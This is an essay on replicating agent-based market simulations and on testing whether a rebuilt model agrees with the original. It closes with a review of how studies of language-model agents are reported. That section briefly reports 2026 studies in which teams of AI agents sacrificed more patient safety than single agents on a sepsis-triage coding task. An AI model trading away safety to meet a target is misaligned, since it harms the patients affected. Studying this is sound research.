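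The article also contains more information about the rule than the two sentences Ratliff-Crain and colleagues present as its full account. In their discussion of results without a delay, Wah and Wellman mention that traders decide whether to submit an order for immediate execution by looking at the best quote on their assigned exchange, not the consolidated feed. This agrees with MarketSim and contradicts the best-guess rule. The remark is easy to miss because it comes several pages after the rule, in an explanation of a minor oddity in a graph. It would have appeared under "Submodels" in an ODD description, with the rest of the trader's behaviour.

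That remark does not specify what price the trader submits, and on this point the article does not match MarketSim well. Setting η to 1 does not switch the rule off, because the trader's price can still be raised to its full valuation and its order sent to the wrong exchange. Together, the article's statements suggest a third rule, in which the trader looks only at its own exchange and submits the price quoted there. Ratliff-Crain and colleagues did not run that version. Their two versions differ in both the quote and the price, so the experiment cannot show how much of the effect comes from each.

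Other evidence suggests that the model's conclusions depend on how traders behave. Duffin and Cartlidge (2018), in *Agent-Based Model Exploration of Latency Arbitrage in Fragmented Financial Markets*, used a simpler version that Wah and Wellman had published in 2013. Its results changed with the size of the traders' margins. When Duffin and Cartlidge replaced the random traders with slightly more intelligent ones, they found that fragmented markets benefited from latency arbitrage. They changed the model deliberately, whereas Ratliff-Crain's team thought they were following the original. Ratliff-Crain (2026), in *Microstructure and Macrobehavior in the Modern U.S. Equity Market*, has since studied the ambiguity experimentally by comparing markets whose traders rely on local quotes with markets whose traders use the consolidated feed.

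### Would the code have been enough?

Many researchers would say that publishing the code resolves the ambiguities in an article. MarketSim lets us partly test that claim. The Strategic Reasoning Group at the University of Michigan released it in 2016, and Wah, Wellman and a co-author cited it as the program used in a 2017 study of markets with a single exchange. It can also simulate two exchanges and a delayed feed.

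The release included example configurations for the 2017 study but none for the 2016 one, so Ratliff-Crain and colleagues wrote the 2016 configurations themselves and did not change the model's code. Before running them, they repeated eight of the 2017 experiments to make sure they were using the program properly, and most of the averages matched.

MarketSim failed to reproduce even the simplest ones. With a single exchange, its traders earned 11 to 18 percent more than Wah and Wellman had reported, depending on the environment. The program the replicators wrote from the article came within half a percent of the published figures. The greedy rule cannot explain the gap, since it makes no difference on a single exchange. Ratliff-Crain and colleagues suspect that the 2016 program had different trading logic or calculated surplus differently, but they could not find the cause.

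The code for sending orders to an exchange also contains an apparent bug. It identifies purchases by testing whether an order's quantity is greater than zero, which is true of every order. The program therefore treats every sale as a purchase and chooses an exchange by comparing asks instead of bids. Suppose a seller will accept 100, and the bid is 104 on its own exchange and 108 on the other. The order should go to the other exchange, but if the lowest ask is on the seller's own exchange, the order stays there and sells for 104.

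The 2017 study would not have exposed this mistake, because its model had only one exchange and so there was nowhere else to send an order. Nobody knows whether the program behind the 2016 article contained the mistake. When the replicators added it to their own model, the results moved further from the published ones in most settings.

The MarketSim code was a later version without the right configurations, so supporters of open code could fairly object that it was the wrong code. The exact program from 2016, with its settings and seeds, would presumably have produced the published numbers. This supports archiving the version behind each article, which takes more care than releasing a program that the group continues to develop.

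Even a perfect rerun of that program would not have revealed that traders were submitting their full valuations, if that is what they did. Someone would have had to compare the code with the article, and Ratliff-Crain's team did so only because their own version disagreed with the published results. They came closest to those results by adding MarketSim's greedy rule to the model they had built from the article's text. This version reproduced the direction of most of the original effects, but its averages were still off when the feed was delayed, with trader surplus 17 percent too low in the example above.

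### An error the article could not have described

In *Rule-Based Trading on an Order-Driven Exchange*, Isaac and Ramaswamy (2022) tried to rebuild a 2002 market model by Chiarella and Iori that has hundreds of citations. Iori told them the original program was no longer available, so they had no code to consult.

In this model, a randomly chosen trader may place an order at each step. The trader predicts a return *r* by weighing up random noise, the gap between the price and the fundamental value, and the average of recent returns. Traders who follow recent returns are called momentum traders. From the current price *p*, the trader then calculates a target price:

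*p*\* = *p* × *e*^(*r*τ)

Here τ is the trader's time horizon and also how long its order lasts. Chiarella and Iori sometimes give τ in steps and sometimes in periods of 100 steps, so its standard value could be 200 or 2. Neither value works, because the published weights can easily give a predicted return of 3. With that return, the target price is about 400 times the current price if τ is 2, and has more than 200 digits if τ is 200.

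Isaac and Ramaswamy came close to the published results only when they set τ to 0.02, which puts the same trader's target 6 percent above the current price. They concluded that the original program must have converted steps into periods twice, dividing by 100 each time. If so, even a complete description of the intended model would not have been enough to reproduce the article's figures, because the program contained a second conversion that no one had noticed.

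With that correction, the rebuilt model matched Chiarella and Iori's findings that busier periods were more volatile and that spreads narrowed when orders lasted longer. It did not match their finding that spreads are very narrow in a market with few participants and widen as more traders join. In the rebuilt model, spreads were wide in thin markets and narrowed at first as participation rose. The model also showed little sign of the volatility clustering that Chiarella and Iori had seen, in which large price changes tend to follow one another.

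The most surprising finding was that momentum trading had almost no effect. Chiarella and Iori had argued that realistic returns required it, but Isaac and Ramaswamy ran the model with and without it, using the same random seed, and got nearly identical prices. The average of recent returns varies by only about 0.0003, whereas the noise term varies by about 1, so even a trader with a large momentum weight barely responds to recent returns. Isaac and Ramaswamy found this by measuring the size of each term in a published equation, and the reversal was not due to a missing detail.

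Rounding mattered in this model only when the tick, the smallest allowed price change, was very large. With a tick of 10, rounding to the nearest tick turns a bid of 106 into 110, so the buyer may offer more than its target price. Isaac and Ramaswamy rounded bids down and asks up to prevent this. They could produce the rise in volatility that Chiarella and Iori describe in their text only when they rounded to the nearest tick instead.

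It is hard to say how many of the 2002 findings were mistaken. The double conversion is an inference from results, and there may be other unidentified differences. For example, Chiarella and Iori reported only about one trade per period under standard settings, which Isaac and Ramaswamy thought strangely few. Without the program, nobody can tell whether that figure was an error or the result of a rule missing from the article.

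### The order of trading and the arithmetic underneath

A missing detail can also leave the main conclusion intact. Comer, Loerch and Axtell (2014), in *Agent Activation in a Replication of the Zero-Intelligence Trader Double Auction Market*, rebuilt four of Gode and Sunder's markets to test whether it mattered when each trader acted. Gode and Sunder had stopped each run after 30 seconds, but the number of offers that fit into that time depends on the computer. Comer and colleagues had to count turns instead, with as many offers in each turn as there were traders.

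They compared four ways of choosing which trader acts next. In the first, the program drew a trader at random for every offer, which is probably what Gode and Sunder did. In the second, it shuffled the traders so that each acted once per turn. In the third, traders whose wealth was far from the average acted more often, and in the fourth, traders whose wealth was close to it did. They ran each combination of market and method 2,000 times, with 5,000 turns per run.

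Efficiency stayed between 97.9 and just under 100 percent throughout, and Comer and colleagues judged that Gode and Sunder would probably have reached the same conclusion with any of the four methods. The time it took for trading to finish was a different matter:

| Average turn of the last trade | Market 1 | Market 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Random draws | 1,377 | 270 |
| Shuffled order | 1,273 | 234 |
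| Traders far from average wealth act more often | 1,919 | 1,300 |
| Traders near average wealth act more often | 2,125 | 1,695 |

The figures for the two wealth-based methods are probably too low, because some of those markets were still trading when the run ended. Gode and Sunder had not studied how long trading lasts, so the choice of method did not undermine their findings, but it would affect the results of anyone who extended their model to study how quickly markets settle. Replacing random draws with a shuffled order made little difference here, although it had mattered a great deal in the Sugarscape comparison. How much a detail matters therefore depends on the model and on what modellers measure.

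Some differences between versions of a model come from details that a modeller would not think to write down. Researchers at the Santa Fe Institute built an artificial stock market in the 1990s and released its code, and others rewrote it in several programming languages. Ratliff-Crain and colleagues recount that Polhill and others used these versions to study how differences in floating-point arithmetic, the way computers store and round decimal numbers, could make a simulation behave differently.

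Most computers cannot store decimals such as 0.1 exactly, so the order in which a program adds three numbers can change the total. In the usual format, adding 0.1 to 0.2 and then adding 0.3 gives a number slightly larger than 0.6, but starting with 0.2 and 0.3 and then adding 0.1 gives 0.6. A trader programmed to sell when a price is above 0.6 might therefore sell in one version and hold in the other, and that one difference changes the prices that every later trader sees. Two programs can thus follow the same written description perfectly and still produce different results. Public code helped here by giving researchers several working versions to compare.

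### How often this happens

These cases cannot be used to estimate a failure rate. Researchers tend to rebuild influential models, and a rebuild that reverses the original result makes a more interesting article than one that confirms it. What counts as a problem also varies between cases, from a changed conclusion about fragmentation to a difference in when trading stops.

A better estimate would require a list of replication attempts, including the uneventful ones, but there are hardly any for market models. Ratliff-Crain and colleagues describe independent replication as particularly rare in this field, and the successes they found are difficult to check. One team stated that its model reproduced an earlier one as a special case, but published no evidence. Another reported relational equivalence but left out the results for lack of space. A third showed that its version produced similar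 general patterns, but not that the two models agreed. Duffin and Cartlidge did show agreement with Wah and Wellman's 2013 model, but only in the direction of the effects and for a single measure.

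## How does the bootstrap test tell a real difference from chance?

Two averages from a simulation that uses random draws will almost never agree exactly, even if the same program produced both. In the first environment with a single exchange, Wah and Wellman reported an average trader surplus of 10,383, and the rebuilt model gave 10,425. To judge whether that gap of 42 reflects a real difference, a replicator has to know how much such averages vary when only the random seeds change, but Wah and Wellman published only the means.

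The 50,000 runs behind each mean came from only 500 sets of traders, which Ratliff-Crain and colleagues call mixtures, with 100 runs per mixture. In one setting, each of the 24 traders has an 83 percent chance of using a strategy that demands a large profit margin, so one mixture might contain 18 such traders and another 22. All 100 runs of a mixture share the same random draw of traders, so the 50,000 runs are not independent experiments.

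### From 5,000 mixtures to an interval

The replicators' solution was to run their own model ten times as much as the original, and to use the extra runs to measure how much a 500-mixture average varies. They did this with a bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly drawing new samples from results already in hand. For each of the 32 settings, the procedure was:

```
run 5,000 mixtures, 100 runs each
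for each mixture: average the surplus over its 100 runs

repeat 1,000 times:
    draw 500 mixtures at random, with replacement
    record the mean of their averages

low, high = the range holding the middle 95% of the 1,000 means
if the published mean is below low or above high:
    reject quantitative alignment
```

Drawing "with replacement" lets the program pick the same mixture more than once in a draw. Each draw imitates what Wah and Wellman did, so the 1,000 means show the range of answers they could have got if they had used the rebuilt program.

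With a single exchange in the first environment, the interval ran from 10,374 to 10,475. The published mean of 10,383 falls inside it, so the gap of 42 between the published and replicated means could easily be chance. With two exchanges and no delay, the interval for the best-guess version ran from 11,606 to 11,688, and the published mean of 11,807 falls outside it. The gap between the means is only 1.4 percent, but 500 mixtures would hardly ever produce it by chance.

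The bootstrap draws whole mixtures, each with all 100 of its runs, rather than single runs. These units of resampling need to be independent of one another, and two runs of the same mixture are not, because a mixture with many demanding traders affects both. *Automated and Distributed Statistical Analysis of Economic Agent-Based Models* (Vandin, Giachini and colleagues, 2021) makes a similar point about time. Successive steps of one run depend on each other, whereas values at the same step in separately seeded runs are independent. A replicator who treated 10,000 steps of one run as 10,000 independent observations would be badly overconfident in the result.

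### Testing the model against itself

Before using the test on Wah and Wellman's results, the replicators checked how often it found a difference where none existed. They set aside 500 of the 5,000 mixtures from their best-guess version at random and used the mean of those 500 in place of the published figure. They then tested that mean against the other 4,500 mixtures, repeating the procedure 1,000 times for each setting. Since one program had produced all the results, every rejection was a mistake, and a test at the 5 percent level should reject about 5 percent of the time.

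They also tried the obvious alternative, a one-sample t-test, on a sample of 500 drawn from the 4,500 remaining mixtures. The test compares the sample's mean with a fixed number by dividing the gap between them by the standard error, which is the typical chance error in the mean.

The t-test wrongly rejected the model's own results far too often, between 17.0 and 48.8 percent of the time depending on the setting, compared with 4.7 to 7.8 percent for the bootstrap. At the stricter 1 percent level, the t-test still wrongly rejected them 6.3 to 35.9 percent of the time, compared with 0.9 to 2.5 percent for the bootstrap.

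Many replicators instead check whether their results follow a normal distribution. That check would not have caught this problem. The next two calculations suggest that the t-test failed for reasons unrelated to the shape of the distribution.

### Why the t-test rejected its own model

The t-test treats the published mean as exact, but that mean is an average over 500 random mixtures and contains as much chance error as the replicator's. If *s*² is the variance of a 500-mixture mean, the gap between two such means has a variance of 2*s*², while the t-test uses *s*². The test rejects when the gap exceeds 1.96*s*, which is only 1.96 / √2 = 1.39 of the gap's true standard deviations. When there is no real difference, a normally distributed gap exceeds that threshold 16.6 percent of the time.

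This mistake is common beyond simulation. *Understanding Replication* (Cumming, 2006) explains that a 95 percent confidence interval contains the mean of an exact repeat of the experiment only 83.4 percent of the time on average. When Cumming and two colleagues asked authors from leading journals in psychology, neuroscience and medicine where repeat means would fall, most seemed to expect about 95 percent inside the interval. Standard-error bars, common in graphs, contain only about 52 percent of repeat means. Anyone who judges a rebuilt model by whether its mean falls within the standard-error bars on a published graph will reject a perfect copy almost half the time.

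The self-test adds a little more variance because its comparison sample comes from a pool of 4,500 mixtures whose own mean is slightly off by chance, with a variance of *s*²/9. The total variance is then (2 + 1/9)*s*², which predicts a false alarm rate of 17.7 percent. Several settings had rates close to this, between 17 and 19 percent.

Something else must explain rates of 30 or 40 percent, and Ratliff-Crain and colleagues do not say what. Their tables suggest clustering, where runs of the same mixture resemble one another. If the t-test treated the 50,000 runs as its sample instead of the 500 mixtures, it would have underestimated the chance error wherever mixtures differed.

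The pattern across settings fits this explanation well. When the equilibrium gives every trader the same strategy, all mixtures are identical and there is nothing to cluster. In the two settings where this happened, the t-test's false-alarm rates were 19.8 and 19.2 percent. The highest rate, 48.8 percent, came from the setting where an average of 83 percent of traders used the demanding strategy. The rate averaged 35 percent in the 14 settings where that strategy's share was at least a tenth, and 20 percent in the other 18. A t-test on 500 mixture averages would not have produced this pattern.

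Very little clustering is needed to do this damage. Let ρ be the share of the variance between runs that comes from differences between mixtures. With 100 runs per mixture, the true variance of the mean is

1 + (100 − 1)ρ

times what it would be if all runs were independent. If ρ is 0.028, this factor is about 3.8, and the predicted false-alarm rate is 49 percent. So mixtures would have to account for less than 3 percent of the variation between runs to produce the worst result in the table. A replicator looking at a scatter plot of those runs would probably not notice any grouping at all.

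The unit of resampling matters because, by the same calculation, a bootstrap that drew single runs in that setting would have produced an interval about half as wide as it should be and rejected the model's own results about 34 percent of the time.

The bootstrap that draws whole mixtures has only one small error left. Its interval allows for chance error in the 500-mixture target but not in the pool of 4,500. The true variance is therefore (1 + 1/9)*s*², which gives a predicted false-alarm rate of 6.3 percent. The observed rate averaged 6.4 percent across the 32 settings. It ranged from 4.7 to 7.8 percent, about the spread expected when each rate is estimated from 1,000 trials.

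| Method at the 5% level | Variance it allows for | Actual variance | Predicted false alarms | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| t-test, no clustering | *s*² | (2 + 1/9)*s*² | 17.7% | 17.0% at the lowest |
| t-test, ρ = 0.028 | *s*² / 3.8 | (2 + 1/9)*s*² | 49% | 48.8% at the highest |
| Bootstrap of mixtures | *s*² | (1 + 1/9)*s*² | 6.3% | 6.4% on average |

These figures also show that the bootstrap itself deserves only part of the credit. If the replicators had run just 500 mixtures of their own and bootstrapped those, they would have been back to a variance of 2*s*² and a false-alarm rate of 16.6 percent. The improvement came from running many more mixtures and from treating the mixture as the unit. A simple formula could have done nearly the same job. Let *d* be the standard deviation of the mixture averages. Dividing the gap by

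*d* × √(1/500 + 1/5,000)

allows for the chance error on both sides. Averages over 500 mixtures are close enough to normal that the bootstrap's freedom from assumptions about shape makes little difference here. With the formula, a replicator could even manage with 500 mixtures, at the price of an interval about a third wider.

Both methods use the rebuilt model's spread in place of the original's, which is unknown. This is reasonable when testing whether the two programs are the same, since identical programs would have the same spread.

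### What passed

For trader surplus, the best-guess version passed at the 95 percent level in 3 of the 32 settings, the three with a single exchange. MarketSim passed in none. The hybrid, which combined the rebuilt model with MarketSim's greedy rule, passed in five: the same three and two of the three with two exchanges and no delay. No version passed in any setting with a delay. None of these three versions matched the arbitrageur's profit in any of its 13 settings.

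The pattern of passes was more useful than the total because it led the replicators to the parts of the model that matter only when there are two exchanges. The test results also matched their reading of the graphs. The hybrid had the best numerical match and also came closest to the original on trading speed, spreads and the number of trades.

MarketSim did much better against the 2017 study. Ratliff-Crain and colleagues report success in seven of eight settings, but one of those passed only at the 99 percent level. At the 95 percent level used above, six succeeded.

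The eighth setting is harder to explain because its published mean, 42,413, fell outside the whole range of bootstrap means, which centred on 42,516. The article gives only a range of 25 to 100 runs per mixture. The replicators used 25 and suggest that the original study may have used more in this setting, but extra runs would make the published mean steadier, so a gap this large would be even less likely to arise by chance. A small difference in the program or configuration seems more plausible.

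### When a pass means little

A published mean can fall inside the interval because the two models agree or because the interval is wide. If Wah and Wellman had averaged 20 mixtures per setting instead of 500, the interval would have been five times as wide. With two exchanges, a delay of 100 steps and no arbitrageur, the test rejected the hybrid's average, which was 208 below the published one, but the same gap would have passed with 20 mixtures.

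A replicator cannot remove the uncertainty in the original study's mean by running the rebuilt model more times. If the original study has *n* independent runs and the replication has *N*, the variance of the gap between their means is σ²/*n* + σ²/*N*, where σ² is the variance of a single run. Extra runs shrink only the second term. The original number of runs, usually chosen without thought for replication, therefore limits how closely anyone can check the result. Suppose an article reports the mean of 30 runs, and the rebuilt model's true mean is a third of a standard deviation away. Even with unlimited runs, a replicator testing at the 5 percent level would miss the difference about 55 percent of the time.

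Small numbers of runs seem to be common. Vandin and colleagues cite a review of 55 agent-based models published in good management journals between 2010 and 2013. Most fell short of an acceptable statistical standard, mainly because they had too few runs.

The test also compares only means. A market in which every run yields a surplus of 10,000 has the same mean as one in which half the runs yield 5,000 and half yield 15,000, but a regulator would care a great deal about the difference. Troitzsch, in *Analysing Simulation Results Statistically*, argues that it is important to describe the distribution of a simulation's results when reporting them. Wah and Wellman reported trading speed and spreads only in graphs, so readers cannot use the article to test even the means of those outcomes numerically.

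A single match can be a coincidence. Ratliff-Crain and colleagues also ran a version that included the apparent bug in how MarketSim sends orders to exchanges. In the third environment, with a delay of 75 steps, this version gave the arbitrageur an average profit of 1,469, compared with the published 1,470. But its figure was 34 percent too high with a delay of 50 steps and 21 percent too low with a delay of 100. Profit rose with the delay in the original and fell in this version, so the two had to match at some delay between 50 and 100 steps. They treat the match as possibly spurious and left the bug out of their main comparison.

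The more versions a replicator tries, the more likely it is that a wrong one will match the published result by chance. Ten open choices with two options each allow 1,024 different programs, and some of the wrong ones will probably match any single published number. A version that matches across many settings and several outcomes is much more convincing.

### When a rejection means little

Running 32 tests also produces false rejections. In the real comparison, which uses a pool of 5,000 mixtures, each test has a false-alarm rate of about 6.2 percent. An exact copy of the original program would therefore fail in about two settings on average, and would have only a 13 percent chance of passing all 32. False alarms can't account for the versions' overall results, because each failed in at least 27 settings, but they make individual near misses hard to interpret. For example, the hybrid failed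 one setting without a delay, where the published mean was outside the 95 percent interval but inside the 99 percent one. This failure could well be a false alarm.

The gap in that setting was 0.35 percent, which is unlikely to change an economist's mind about stock exchanges. The test doesn't take practical importance into account, because it compares the gap only with chance variation. In the second environment, the best-guess version failed with a gap of 0.12 percent, although it had passed in the first with a gap of 0.40 percent. The second environment has 238 traders instead of 24, so its average surplus varies much less in proportion to its size, and the interval is narrower.

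White, Rassweiler and colleagues, in *Ecologists should not use statistical significance tests to interpret simulation model results*, object to such tests altogether, because significance depends on the number of runs and a researcher can run a simulation as many times as the computer allows. In one study they describe, researchers modelled lobsters, sea urchins and seaweed, and ran 8,000 simulations for each of three assumptions about how lobsters feed. The differences were significant at a level below one in a quadrillion. The researchers dismissed this as a product of the sample size and concluded that the assumption made little difference to the ecosystem.

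White and colleagues also argue that such a test is pointless because the modeller already knows the null hypothesis is false. The modeller has changed an assumption, so the results must differ at least slightly. I think this argument is weaker for replication, where nobody knows beforehand whether the second program implements the same model.

Still, two programs written independently will nearly always differ in some detail, such as rounding, and enough runs will expose it. White and colleagues recommend measuring the size of the difference and deciding beforehand how large a difference would matter.

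### Setting the margin first

Equivalence testing turns that advice into a procedure. An ordinary test assumes that two models agree until the data show otherwise. An equivalence test assumes that they differ by at least some margin, and the replicator has to show that they don't:

1. Before comparing any results, choose the largest difference that would not matter, such as 3 percent of the published mean.
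2. Calculate a 90 percent confidence interval for the difference between the two models' means, allowing for chance error on both sides.
3. Declare the models equivalent if the whole interval lies within the margin, from −3 to +3 percent.

The 90 percent interval misses the true difference 5 percent of the time on each side. If that difference is at one edge of the margin, only a miss on one side can produce a false pass, so the error rate is 5 percent. With too few runs, the interval is too wide to fit within the margin, and the replicator cannot claim a match.

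Ratliff-Crain and colleagues did not run an equivalence test, but the 95 percent intervals they published are slightly wider than the ones it needs and can stand in for them. With a margin of 3 percent, the results look quite different:

| Program | Compared with | Passes the bootstrap test at 95% | Interval entirely within 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-guess version | 2016 article | 3 of 32 | 6 of 32 |
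| MarketSim | 2016 article | 0 of 32 | 0 of 32 |
| Hybrid | 2016 article | 5 of 32 | 25 of 32 |
| MarketSim | 2017 article | 6 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

The hybrid looks barely better than the best-guess version under the bootstrap test, but clearly different from it under the equivalence test. The hybrid's seven failures are exactly the settings in the first environment that include an arbitrageur. All eight comparisons with the 2017 article would pass even with a margin of half a percent.

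The 3 percent margin was chosen after seeing the results, which leaves it open to abuse. The choice matters less than usual here because any margin from 3 to 6 percent gives the same counts.

A wider margin also means that a replication needs fewer runs. Vandin and colleagues propose that modellers keep adding runs until the confidence interval is as narrow as they need, instead of picking a round number in advance. Halving the width takes about four times as many runs. With a 3 percent margin and about 71 mixtures on each side, two identical programs would have a 90 percent chance of passing for a single exchange in the first environment.

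It is difficult to choose a margin that protects the study's conclusions. In the second environment, Wah and Wellman's traders earned 136,140 with one exchange and 136,542 with two exchanges, a delay of 100 steps and no arbitrageur, so splitting the market helped them by 0.3 percent. In the hybrid, the figures were 136,130 and 134,830, so splitting the market hurt them by 1 percent. Both of the hybrid's averages pass the equivalence test with a 3 percent margin, yet the conclusion is reversed. That margin is small enough to check a claim that arbitrage reduces traders' surplus by 43 percent, but far too large to check a claim based on a difference of 0.3 percent.

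## What do reports on interacting AI agents leave out?

Tests of agreement are useful only once somebody has rebuilt the simulation. Ratliff-Crain and colleagues struggled to rebuild traders whose rules fit into a few lines of code. A language model has no such rules to publish, so anyone rebuilding an AI-agent study depends on the original researchers' account of what they sent the model and what they did with its replies. Downes and colleagues checked such accounts in 28 published simulations, looking for places where a replicator would have to guess.

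### How the review worked

The review covers papers from 2023 to 2026 in conferences, journals and preprint categories that the team chose in advance. Each simulation had to include at least one language-model agent that acted repeatedly, kept some state from one step to the next, and interacted with another party in a social, economic or political setting. The team started with 48 papers, dropped 16 after reading titles and abstracts, and dropped four more at the next stage, including one it could not retrieve.

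The coder checked whether an independent programmer could determine each detail on a long list from the paper and its linked material alone, or would have to guess. Some details concern the whole simulation, such as who acts when. Others concern each model used, or the main call site. A call site is a point where the program requests an output from a language model. In Struski and colleagues' market, the main one is the request for a trader's price.

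A detail scored 2 if the programmer could set it correctly without guessing, 1 if the paper named it but left something important open, and 0 if the paper settled nothing about it. For example, a statement that agents have a memory module scores 1, because it doesn't specify what goes into the memory, how the program turns it into text, or when the program clears it. Every score of 0 or 1 also added an entry to a list of open choices, which two programmers could make differently without contradicting the paper.

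### The design is clear, the model call is not

Details about the simulation as a whole scored 1.52 out of 2 on average. Scheduling scored highest, at 1.73, followed by the agents' architecture (what they remember and can do) at 1.63. Scheduling's score is encouraging, since the order of turns caused so much trouble in the Sugarscape comparison.

Details about the models scored only 0.48. None of the 28 papers gave a system fingerprint, which identifies the exact version of the software a provider was running. Authors cannot always supply one. Downes and colleagues had none for their own experiment because the hosting service does not reveal it.

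The next table shows how many papers received each score for ten details of the main call site. Row totals differ because the coder left out details that did not apply or were in files the team could not obtain.

| Detail | Fully stated | Partly stated | Not stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which information goes into the prompt | 22 | 5 | 0 |
| Fixed wording of the prompt | 13 | 6 | 3 |
| How the program turns each variable into text | 11 | 6 | 5 |
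| Order and placement of the prompt's parts | 2 | 15 | 5 |
| How much history the agent sees | 12 | 14 | 2 |
| How the program extracts an action from the reply | 3 | 14 | 11 |
| What makes a reply invalid | 3 | 15 | 10 |
| Whether and how the program tries again | 0 | 4 | 23 |
| What happens after the last failed attempt | 0 | 3 | 23 |
| How often replies fail | 0 | 2 | 25 |

The lower half of the table concerns failed replies, such as a trader answering, "I would bid $1.90, or $1.95 if the spread is still wide." The program could take the first price, take the last one, ask again, or skip the trader's turn, and each rule produces a slightly different market. But 85 percent of the papers do not mention retries, and 93 percent do not report how often replies fail. The missing rule hardly matters if failures are rare. Only 0.4 percent of replies failed in the team's own experiment, but readers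 of most of the 28 papers cannot tell whether failures were also rare in those studies.

In the review, 77 percent of the scores for building prompts and handling replies (236 of 306) were below 2. Of the 306 scores, 133 (43 percent) were zeros, meaning the detail was missing, and 103 (34 percent) were ones, meaning it was partly reported.

No paper fully specified its main model call. This overstates the problem, because a paper had to score 2 on all twelve of these details, and on four of them no paper did. One of the four is the failure rate, a result that a programmer doesn't need in order to rebuild the simulation. Excluding it would lower the 77 percent only to 75.

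The papers left about 25 choices open on average. A study of language models playing repeated two-player games left the fewest open, with 10, and a study of a simulated social network left the most, with 40. The four papers in the economic and market group left between 15 and 33 open.

Papers that drew policy conclusions described their main model call less fully (average score 0.72) than papers that made claims about mechanisms (1.00). The policy papers also tended to have more complicated agents, and the team did not test whether the difference in scores could be due to chance.

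### How far to trust the scores

One coder did all the scoring, so nobody knows how often two coders would agree. The instrument was also new. The team developed it on nine of the papers, then applied it unchanged to the other 19. Choosing between a 1 and a 2 takes judgement, and a coder who scored every 1 as a 2 would report 43 percent instead of 77. The team was also arguing for its own reporting standard, ODD+LLM, which gave it a reason to notice gaps.

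The count of open choices may be too high, judging by one of the reviewed papers. The review lists 21 open choices for a 2025 study by Ariel Flint Ashery and others, in which pairs of language models repeatedly choose names and the whole group settles on one. Downes and colleagues checked six of these closely and found the answers to four in the supplementary material and to a fifth in the main text, so only one of the six was really open. They also call the paper well documented by current standards, although its main call site scored 0.64, below the average of 0.90. The list may therefore be a better count of what a reader could easily miss than of what nobody could find out.

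Complicated simulations prompt a model for several purposes, such as acting, reflecting and summarising memories. The coder scored only the main one, so the review would also miss gaps in the others.

The finding that reports omit how failed replies were handled is the most reliable, because it does not depend on how leniently one judges partial descriptions. A more thorough search of supplements and code might still find some of the missing rules.

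### Clear descriptions of weak checks

In *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation* (2025), Maik Larooij and Petter Törnberg reviewed 35 papers and examined a different weakness, how researchers check such simulations against reality. According to a summary of the review in *Validating Generative Agent-Based Models* (Sen, Ahnert and colleagues, 2025), most papers do some validation, but it is often improvised and has little to do with the simulation's final outcome. For example, a team might ask people whether the agents' posts sound human, and then draw conclusions about political polarisation.

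This doesn't contradict validation's respectable score of 1.46 out of 2 in the 28-paper review, because the two reviews measured different things. Downes and colleagues scored whether a reader could tell what the researchers had checked, so a paper could get full marks for clearly describing an irrelevant check.

### Three studies of the agents themselves

Both reviews cover social simulation, so they leave out much of the work that studies AI agents themselves. Three studies from 2026 show how some of this work is reported, but they are too few to represent the field.

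In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked whether a team of agents behaves as safely as a single agent running on the same model. In one task, the agents wrote a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95 percent of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient, which was impossible on the test data. A team of one manager and eight programmers usually gave up more safety than a single agent did. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's program than for the single agent's.

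*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied agents that work for different people but share a resource. In one of its four environments, 4 to 16 researchers each had an agent to manage their computing jobs, and the shared budget was too small for all of them. Teams running on Claude Opus 5 achieved 30 percent of the best possible value, compared with 64 percent for one agent that served everybody.

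The third study, Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar's *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2026), is closest to the market models. Language models compete on a simulated freelance platform. In each round, an agent either bids for jobs or trains to improve a skill, and the platform picks winners by price and reputation. When the platform revealed earlier winning prices, agents undercut one another and bids fell.

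| | Srinivasan and colleagues | Paliskara and colleagues | Chiu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model version | Names of five Claude models; exact version of the agent software | Names of five models, with the reasoning setting in each environment | Short names of eight models, with a reference to an appendix for full identifiers |
| Prompts | Agents' prompts mostly described; the prompt for annotating transcripts printed in abridged form, with the full text in the code | Complete text for worked examples, including tools and users' messages; judges' prompts in full | System instructions, a sample of what an agent sees each round, and the reasoning prompts |
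| Turn order | The software can run agents concurrently or in rounds; no statement of which mode each experiment used | Separate rules for each of the four environments | All agents choose once per round, without seeing rivals' current bids |
| Output format and failures | Rules for excluding runs, with counts for the worst cases in one task | Rules for excluding runs, with counts for each setting; a rule for agents that send empty replies | A fixed reply format with three fields, and a sample reply |
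| Code | Links to the experiments, the analysis and the agent software | A promise to release three environments, with a warning that the repository may not be public yet | A statement that the framework is publicly available |

These studies report a lot that a replicator needs. Chiu and colleagues, for example, give the formulas for reputation and skill, and step-by-step procedures for the market and for matching agents with jobs. That is more detail than Wah and Wellman give for the greedy rule, which they describe in two sentences.

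### Why the wording has to be there

Printed prompts let readers question a study's conclusions as well as rebuild the study. Paliskara and colleagues found that adding a leader to a team improved its results. When the leader was also told to rank jobs strictly by value, teams of four and eight did better than the single agent that served everyone. But even without that addition, every leader was told to spend the budget where it would do the most good, while the single agent was told to do its best for everyone. The led teams' advantage over the single agent may therefore come partly from the wording of the prompts rather than the organisation of the team. Paliskara and colleagues point out this difference, and readers can check it in the printed prompts.

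Srinivasan and colleagues make the same kind of check harder. Some of their changes to the team told the agents to care about safety, so a fair comparison needed a single agent with a similar instruction. They added two sentences to a single agent's instructions and used that agent to set one end of the range that a successful team should reach. The paper describes those two sentences but does not print them. A replicator would have to find them in the code or write new ones, which might change the range.

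This resembles the greedy rule, which was also described in ordinary language instead of being stated exactly. Ratliff-Crain and colleagues could list the plausible readings of that rule and program them, but a replicator can't try every way of telling an agent that it is responsible for safety, because there are too many to list.

### Turns, clocks and rules in unexpected places

Reports on interacting AI agents leave out some of the same details as reports on the older models. According to Sen and colleagues, the most important choice in running a simulation of this kind is whether agents act one after another or simultaneously. If the agents in a team work concurrently, a programmer may start before or after a colleague has finished a file, whereas if they work in rounds, the software sets the order. Srinivasan and colleagues describe their agents as running concurrently, but their software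 offers both modes, and the consulting task has rounds.

Stating the rule for when agents act does not always make a run repeatable. In one of Paliskara and colleagues' environments, personal assistants arrange a shared food order or booking, which closes after 21 minutes or when somebody commits to it. The assistants all run at the same time, in real time, so which one acts first depends partly on how quickly the provider's servers respond. Gode and Sunder's 30-second markets had the same problem with repeatability.

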